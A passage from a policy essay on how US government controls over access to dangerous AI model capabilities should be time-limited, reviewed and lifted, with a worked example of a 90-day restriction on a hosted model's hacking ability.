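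Officials could hold back a model for political reasons, or only large companies might be able to afford the process. A statute should therefore give the agency a deadline and make it explain any refusal to a court, in private if necessary. The appeals panel in Bernstein's case found similar protections missing. Congress could still allow emergency letters, but require Commerce to replace each one with a reasoned public decision within, say, 14 days.

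### How the control should end

Officials often prefer to keep discretion over when a restriction ends, since they cannot foresee every change in a threat. That discretion also gives them leverage, because a company that doesn't know what will end a restriction may agree to demands unrelated to the original danger.

If a control states the conditions for lifting it, the company has something to work toward. Commerce could, for example, promise to lift a control when an independent tester confirms that new safeguards block the dangerous task. This fails if the condition is impossible to meet, such as a guarantee against all future jailbreaks, or if the tester has no time to do the work.

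With a fixed expiry date, the government has to justify continuing a control. But the danger can outlast the date, so officials need a way to renew the control, and they may start renewing it out of habit. Requiring a new comparison with open models before each renewal would make habitual renewal harder.

Suppose testers find in March that a hosted model has a hacking ability no open model has, and they expect open models to catch up in four to seven months. Commerce could restrict unvetted users' access to that ability for 90 days, until June, and renew the restriction until September if open models still lagged. By October the testers might find that anyone could download a model with the same ability, and the control would lapse. If the developer fixed its safeguards in April, it could ask for a test and get the restriction lifted early.

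Each ability would need its own schedule for lifting controls, because open models may catch up on hacking long before they do on biology. The license requirement for closed weights should last longer, until open models match the closed model on every dangerous ability that justified the control, because a leaked copy keeps all the model's abilities.
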